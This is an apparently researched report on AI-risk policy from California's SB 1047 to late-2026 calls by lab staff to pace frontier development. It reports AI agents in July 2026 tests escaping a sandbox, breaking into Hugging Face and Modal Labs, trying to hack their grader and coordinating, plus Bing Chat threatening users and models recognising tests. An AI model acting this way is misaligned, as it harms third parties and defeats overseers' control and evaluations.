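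Li still had reason to worry about openness. Once a model is published, nobody can recall it, so its developer would have to do all the safety work before releasing it. Bengio accepted that this would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for much more advanced open models, but thought the caution justified. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who sympathized with the bill's aims, gave another reason for concern in Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). Coalitions of researchers and public bodies also train large models, he said, and other scientists depend on them to understand the technology.

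The two sides also disagreed about how soon the danger might come. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues thought some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades." They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is only partly right, because a company loses nothing by being liable for harm that never happens, but it pays for the audits and lawyers either way.

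In response to Hinton's endorsement of a letter from more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, LeCun said many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat, he blamed their inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead." That explanation doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio, who had been in the field as long as he had and did not work for a frontier lab, though it might fit some young engineers.

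Both camps had other interests. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), and Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's article. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that such regulation was too early, but after several amendments the company said that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs."

### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, however, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

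His first objection was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The objection has held up well. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training and from using more computing power to answer, rather than from size alone.

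Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a company used its model. It would apply the same strict standards to a large model doing basic tasks as to one making critical decisions. The 2026 report supports this objection too, since it lists deployment as one of the three conditions for loss of control. But a developer can't know in advance where customers will use a general-purpose model, so a law that regulates uses would not cover some of what only the developer can test.

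Finally, he wanted any Californian rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science," and complained that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Several members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. This is the least convincing part of the veto, because the companies held much of the evidence he was asking for, and the bill would have required them to test their models, show the results to auditors and report incidents.

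### How much evidence is enough?

By then researchers were having the same argument in more general terms. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, including Li and Narayanan, wrote that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy." They proposed first to classify the risks and study how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. They would then classify the possible policies and draw up a plan that matched responses to circumstances.

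*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing, though it admits that nobody wants to be against evidence. Suppose a government will regulate only after somebody proves a danger. The companies have the best information about dangers, and they choose what to publish. Lawyers advise companies of all kinds to be careful about writing down faults, because an opponent could use the document in court. The public record then looks reassuring, and the government concludes that it has no grounds to demand more.

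Their example is Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published an account of the cause, so researchers could not find out why the chatbot had made the threats.

Casper and colleagues give other reasons why the existing evidence may mislead. Researchers study what they can measure, and subtle harms to society are hard to measure in a laboratory. Past success is also weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth launch. And the AI industry employs or funds many of the people who study AI. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not list, among them Li and a vice-president of Meta. The criticism is fair, since readers of a policy article should know about such ties, but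 it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

They propose treating two kinds of rule differently. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. A process rule governs how the developer does it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, because nobody knows what to ban, but it is a reason to pass a process rule now, because the rule will reduce that ignorance.

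Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and publishing risk assessments. By their count, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part as of February 2025. The United States had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible," which may be true of registering a model but is harder to believe of a full outside risk assessment. Still, the distinction between process rules and substantive rules explains much of the dispute over SB 1047. Most of the bill was process rules, and its supporters called it light. But it also had a substantive rule that banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and its opponents saw a law that could make a developer pay for a catastrophe.

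The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both favour gathering evidence now and asking for more before governments impose heavy restrictions. Bommasani and his co-authors set their high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, and the same article called for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but not always. The groups differ over how long a government may reasonably wait and whether a call for more research is usually sincere. Bommasani and Casper later both joined the writing group for the 2026 international report.

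### California tries again

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to advise the state. Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of their report, and Bengio was among the draft's reviewers. The three advisers published the report in June 2025 without endorsing or opposing any particular bill.

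The work went surprisingly far towards the other side, considering who led it. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence includes predictions as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They found that evidence about loss of control had grown since their March draft, and warned that the chance to act might not last.

They drew on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and paid to spread doubt about it. The early internet's designers trusted its small community of users, though specialists were warning about weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it spread out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. By the time the internet was a commercial product, its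 weaknesses were very hard to remove. The tobacco case supports a duty to disclose, while the internet case is closer to the worry about AI's unintended consequences, because the student meant no damage.

The report's main recommendations were disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. These measures were meant to produce the evidence that both sides said they lacked.

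Wiener took up much of this in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law has no shutdown requirement and no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

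Each side gave something up in SB 53. Newsom accepted the kind of threshold he had criticized a year earlier, since the law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Supporters of the first bill lost its compulsory yearly audit. Bengio had written in 2024 that society could not let companies "grade their own homework." SB 53 still largely lets companies assess themselves, but it requires them to publish how they intend to do so.

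Companies also only have to report very serious incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. The law probably did not require Anthropic to tell the state about a false tip that no police officer had read.

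## June to December 2026: AI company staff and chiefs ask to slow down

In 2023 most of the people who asked AI companies to pause worked outside those companies, and no leading laboratory paused. In the second half of 2026 the companies' own researchers and chief executives began asking for a way to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and over the summer several AI models broke into outside companies' computers during tests.

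### Anthropic's June figures

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark reported how much of the company's own work Claude was doing. They wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | More than 80% |
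| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months before) | 76% |
| How much faster Claude made a small training program run | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times |
| How often Claude's idea for the next research step beat a person's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% |

Several of these figures are less reliable than they look, and Favaro and Clark mostly explain why. They call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In March the company polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they got about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thought that was too high as well.

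The last row comes from 129 moments that the team picked because the person had gone off track. At 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' ideas won only about 20 percent of the time.

Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount either. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If half of a project is writing code and half is deciding what to try and checking the results, making only the coding eight times as fast makes the project about 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review had already become a bottleneck.

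A safety experiment is harder to discount. The company gave Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap between a floor score and a ceiling score they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

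Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. They expected Anthropic to do so if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. They wrote that this would be hard to arrange because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead.

*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down." Days earlier, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. His suspicion was reasonable, because a company gives up little by promising to stop only if every rival stops too. Anthropic's internal figures were also open to doubt, since the company had collected them itself and, as of June, no outsider had checked them.

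### The July break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). OpenAI had been testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on cybersecurity problems, and the agents went into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

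A few days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three organizations' systems, which it blamed on a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Meta reported a similar case in early August. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) mentions observers who pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

The observers had a good point. The models were also doing cybersecurity exercises, so the incidents are poor evidence of what a model does for an ordinary customer. They are better evidence about containment, because a company that switches off a model's guardrails is relying on the test environment to contain it. OpenAI's test environment failed to do that, and the victim found out before OpenAI did.

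Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was troubled by how OpenAI's agents had behaved together, although nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. By his account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to break into the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Anthropic had found no such coordination in its own incidents, so the behaviour of OpenAI's agents is harder to dismiss as the result of pushing a tool too hard at a task. But an agent that sacrifices itself for a test score hardly shows the survival instinct that Yann LeCun said AI would lack.

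Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defences against the new capabilities. This worry is narrower than Geoffrey Hinton's or Yoshua Bengio's, because better defences against hackers would largely address it. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its next model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns, and it released the model in early September.

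### What the July letter asked for

On 28 July AI company employees published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website listed 1,171 names, and a day later Nolan counted more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

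The signatories warned of a real risk that automated research would push AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but would like the option of one.

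That is much less than the signatories of the 2023 pause letter demanded, which helps explain why people who run AI companies could sign. It also addresses verification, which the earlier letter left open. Verification tools might include a way for inspectors to tell what a data centre is being used for. Research on such tools is among the mildest forms of policy attention, but it is meant to enable one of the most severe.

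Some signatories added personal reasons. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that the technology had surprised her "again and again" however often she updated her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still found the recent pace shocking. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that competition would leave smaller and smaller margins for error. His colleague Leo Gao compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that no company would stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would let everyone who saw a need for coordination know that the others saw it too.

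These people see unreleased models, so their surprise has some value as evidence. But, as with the 2023 statements, the signatories were self-selected, and there is no count of those who declined. They were not defying management either, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

### September's warnings

In early September Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, in which he wrote that once one grasps the stakes, "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern."

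Two days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. In the post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he says he spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so his work helped make the models more capable, although reports often call him a safety researcher. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

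The reports also disagree about who put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent. Veiga credits Coxon, but Axios and others quote the figure from Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The words quoted from Coxon contain no percentage and give a much earlier date. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

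Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video for the non-profit Palisade Research that he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction. He called this "ridiculously high," according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The story gives no time span for his estimate.

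Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. This is stronger evidence than his percentage, because a company's head of alignment science should know whether it has a plan.

Others joined in that week. Paul Christiano, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and others in 2016, had just joined OpenAI's board. He saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety resignations or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023, and considered this case different because current staff backed the person who had left.

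Coxon's post had over 110 million views within about a day, but not everyone was persuaded. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was sure that runaway AI self-improvement was only months away. It wasn't, which shows that people who have worked in a laboratory can misjudge what is coming. Some people saw Hubinger's post as marketing for Anthropic's share sale, which could value the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic also planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies have to be careful about what they tell investors, so the warning is unlikely to have been only marketing, though lawyers also tend to list every conceivable risk.

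### Amodei changes his mind about slowing down

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could hardly act, deceive or attack anything, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that by 2026 researchers could learn plenty from existing models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument directly answers Andrew Ng's old objection that nobody could work on the problem productively yet.

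Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (by March to September 2027), a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

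He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can report incidents and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
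3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first step matters most, because without it the public has to take a company's word that it has slowed down. Altman replied the same day that the evaluators were "a great idea" and that OpenAI would have them too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei's real aim was to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

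Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and he expected progress to keep seeming fast. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that the companies' version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot." He argued that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down," and that the companies exaggerate how far they are waiting for each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models that September, which supports his argument, although OpenAI said that it was holding back a more powerful one.

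Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to another gap between words and actions, saying that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

### METR checks Anthropic's figures

On 5 November the outside evaluator METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR access to internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment.

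METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At the central estimate, progress that used to take a year would take six months, and the range implied anywhere from four to about nine. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

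A doubling of speed is far less than the eightfold rise in code, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Still, I. J. Good had no measurement of this kind in 1965, though one doubling could be either the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time gain.

The result seems to have surprised METR's team, who had not expected a large acceleration, so it probably wasn't due to bias towards finding one. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

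But outsiders cannot check the most important part. Anthropic blacked out the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says the public version lacks some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions about risk. The steady acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. Someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz, who thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away, wants Congress to see the whole report, which seems sensible whether or not his forecast is right.

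### The White House and China

The Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules on AI, but by July it was restricting individual models. It used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan says these interventions had few rules and little transparency. Blocking a release is one of the strongest forms of policy attention, and the government did it without first passing a general law on disclosure or testing.

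President Trump's statements changed several times during the autumn. On 13 September he played down the need to check AI development but acknowledged a need for some regulation. The Associated Press reported the next day that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax." On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

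The tone varied more than the policy. Trump wanted to manage some dangers but did not want to accept strict rules, usually because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Whether China would refuse is a question for diplomats, and the two governments began to talk. Xi Jinping had warned in July that AI must not escape human control. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other, according to Axios. The channel could be useful after another case like Hugging Face. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Bloomberg's columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed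 that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks. None of this commits either country to slow down or lets either inspect the other's laboratories, which Anthropic had said a pause would need.

### Voters and the next Congress

Axios noted in September that the American public had soured on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before the warnings about extinction spread. At the elections on 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The results are good evidence that AI had become unpopular in the places that voted, but they don't show how many people fear losing control of it, and people in towns facing a new data centre are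 not a representative sample of the country.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Their leaders have called for a bill on AI (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Senator Bernie Sanders had already called for a ban on superintelligence, a proposal that goes well beyond disclosure. More than half of the AI researchers in a November survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

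Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states must not get there first and because he believes that AI can be built safely. He wants a law with five parts:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and audits
- evaluators inside the companies
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
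- measures to pace the frontier as a whole

The speed limit, the newest idea, would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it let a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip in Philadelphia, so a similar fault could easily outlast a two-week wait. A 90-day wait would have given the company time to find it, provided people spent that time looking.

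Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called it "regulatory capture," meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The usual worry that rules burden small rivals most applies to the compulsory audits. But a limit on using stronger models to build their successors would most restrict the companies that have the strongest models, including Anthropic.

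In early December, Anthropic's 14-day wait was still voluntary, as was the promise it and OpenAI had made to let evaluators in. Legislation had largely stalled in the outgoing Congress. The new Congress is more willing to legislate, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a strict law would need many Republican votes.

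## How the views of prominent figures differ at the end of 2026

The new Congress will hear from well-known people who disagree about what would go wrong, how likely it is, how soon it could happen and what governments should do. The table gives the latest positions of twelve of them. A year in brackets marks a view from before autumn 2026.

| Person | What would go wrong | How likely | How soon | What to do |
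|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | A superintelligence that nobody can steer kills everyone | Above 95% (undated) | No date | Stop development everywhere |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI takes control, or removes people who are in its way | "Significant chance" | Congress may have a year to act | Independent testing, a global containment body |
| Yoshua Bengio | Autonomous agents escape control, or people abuse them | About 20% (2023) | Human-level AI between 2028 and 2043 (2023) | Treaties like those on nuclear arms |
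| Stuart Russell | Whoever wins the race to AGI cannot control it (2025) | No figure of his own | No date | Binding safety rules (2024) |
| Dario Amodei | AI swarms hijack computers, and later AI escapes control | 25% that things go very badly (2025) | A dangerous swarm by September 2027 | Compulsory audits and a speed limit, but no pause |
| Sam Altman | AI hacking outruns society's defences | Above zero (2025) | No date | Pace development, let evaluators in |
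| Sayash Kapoor | Institutions fail to adapt to powerful, widely available AI | Rejects such estimates | As fast as institutions change | Resilience and reform |
| Ramez Naam | Doubts that AI will run away | No figure | No explosion soon | Collect better data |
| Yann LeCun | Faulty designs, which engineers will correct (2023) | Below 0.01% (2024) | Only after new designs (2023) | Opposed California's first safety bill (2024) |
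| Margaret Mitchell | Companies harm people and gather power (2023) | No figure | Already happening (2023) | Drop AGI as the field's goal (2025) |
| David Sacks | Big companies write rules that suit themselves | No figure | No date | Reject Amodei's plan |
| Andrew Yao | AI copies or improves itself without approval (2024) | No figure | No date | International red lines (2024) |

### Those who want development stopped

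Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die. Their best argument is that companies can make a model more capable without understanding how it works inside. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, they compare AI companies to imaginary physicists who can grow nuclear bombs without understanding them. Real physicists had to understand the bomb in detail before they could build one, so their ignorance kept everyone safe for a long time.

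That is a strong reason for caution but a weaker one for near-certainty. Farmers bred better animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics and mostly got what they wanted, though they never bred an animal more intelligent than humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the case for stopping holds even if the risk is lower than they estimate. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, also on the book's website, they write that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to an average of 400 million deaths. But a government also has to consider how much risk would remain after a ban. If careful developers obeyed and careless ones carried on in secret, the 5 percent might not fall much, and people would lose any medicines that AI would have helped to find.

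### Scientists who want public limits

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, thinks AI could remove people as a by-product of doing its job. In September he gave the example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would realize that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in.

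The second half of the example supports the sceptics, but Hinton doesn't think understanding is enough. He said more intelligence might make people safer if the machines' main concern were human well-being, but at present their main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them."

In November he was asked whether AI might exterminate humanity, and he said there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it. In September, after a closed briefing for senators, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test models, much as the American drug regulator checks medicines. In October he and 400 other scientists called for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating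 alien beings’*).

Hinton says that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not its brakes. Drug regulation does act as a brake, though, because a company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it. Drug trials are also an imperfect guide to testing AI because AI models, unlike drugs, can recognize tests, and they have become better at it. Evaluators would therefore need access to a company's internal records as well as to the finished model.

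Bengio told AFP in September that humanity is "losing control" of AI. He considers autonomous agents the central threat because they break into computers and could manipulate people, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In a post that month, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he pointed out that agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and had worked together towards goals nobody had specified. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers."

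Bengio wants treaties and guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Such a treaty would depend on verification tools that don't yet exist and that AI company staff asked for in July. His non-profit, LawZero, also has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments to build advanced AI that people can trust. If it succeeded, it would show that a safe design is possible, but other developers would not have to use it.

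Russell's best argument relies on what the companies' own leaders believe. In the 2025 remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he said that even the chief executives in the race believe the winner may well cause human extinction, and he called it a race "towards the edge of a cliff." The argument is effective against the executives, who can hardly accuse him of exaggerating, but it adds no evidence about the risk because their estimates were guesses.

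Some eminent Chinese scientists want similar limits. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award in 2000, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement with Bengio and Russell in Beijing in March 2024. One of its red lines was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Zhang had also signed the 2023 sentence on extinction. Their support weakens the claim that nobody in China would consider slowing down, though scientists do not decide what the Chinese government does.

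### Company leaders who build and warn

Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly." Elon Musk has given an estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the risk is above zero and deserves serious attention. All four run companies that build frontier models.

*If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, criticizes developers who build AI despite believing it could kill everyone. A drug company that believed its pill had a 25 percent chance of doing so would not be allowed to sell it, and nobody would admire the company for admitting the risk.

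The leaders answer that a company that stops alone only lets others get ahead. Amodei signed the July *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a comment on that statement, Stephanie Chan of Google named Hassabis as one of those who publicly support having the ability to slow down.

Whether this answer works depends on the incentives the companies face. Vincent Conitzer, a game theorist as well as an AI researcher, reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people at an October meeting disagreed about whether the companies' situation was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

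An invented example shows what the disagreement is about. Two companies must each decide whether to build a self-improving AI:

- If neither builds, each gets 80 points.
- If only one builds, it gets 100 and the other gets 40.
- If both build, each gets 70.
- If anybody builds, there is some chance that everyone dies and gets nothing.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If its rival holds back, a company averages 90 points by building and 80 by holding back. If its rival builds, it averages 63 by building and 36 by holding back. Each company therefore builds regardless of what the other does, and both end up with 63 when they could have had 80. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither company has a reason to keep a promise to stop unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

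If the risk is 30 percent, building alone is worth only 70. Each company now prefers to hold back if it is sure the other is doing the same, so inspections might be enough. Either would still build if it expected the other to. A leader who really believes the risk is 25 percent or more therefore has a selfish reason to want inspectors, and Amodei has asked for them.

The answer is a better excuse for staying in the race than for speeding it up. In September, the same month Altman welcomed the call for a slowdown, OpenAI's Noam Brown was reported as saying that getting models to do AI research was by far the company's top priority, ahead of making models that sell. The economist Noah Smith quotes the report in his introduction to an essay by Naam. Hinton is not persuaded that Anthropic must press on in case China gets there first. He told Kennedy it is good that the company at least talks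 about the dangers, but he would rather slow everybody down than help the most careful company win.

### AI as a "normal technology"

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They meant that AI is normal in the way electricity and the internet are, and they contrasted this view with treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. So many readers misunderstood the word that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it did not mean mundane or predictable. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, still rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also rejects it, and thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains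 the essay's popularity, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

In November 2026 Rishi Bommasani joined Kapoor and Narayanan in founding a research organization, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that society will transform only as fast as people and organizations can change. AI might find a promising drug in a day, for instance, but clinical trials take years. They criticize company heads who ignore such bottlenecks. They also criticize some of the industry's fiercest critics, who, like those company heads, believe that capability decides everything and therefore concentrate on slowing it down. They are equally critical of people who treat bottlenecks as a reason to change nothing, and they want to know how drug testing could become faster.

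They think alignment is only one of several defences, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If anybody can get a dangerous model, aligning the leading companies' models will not be enough. They want society to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected part of the work.

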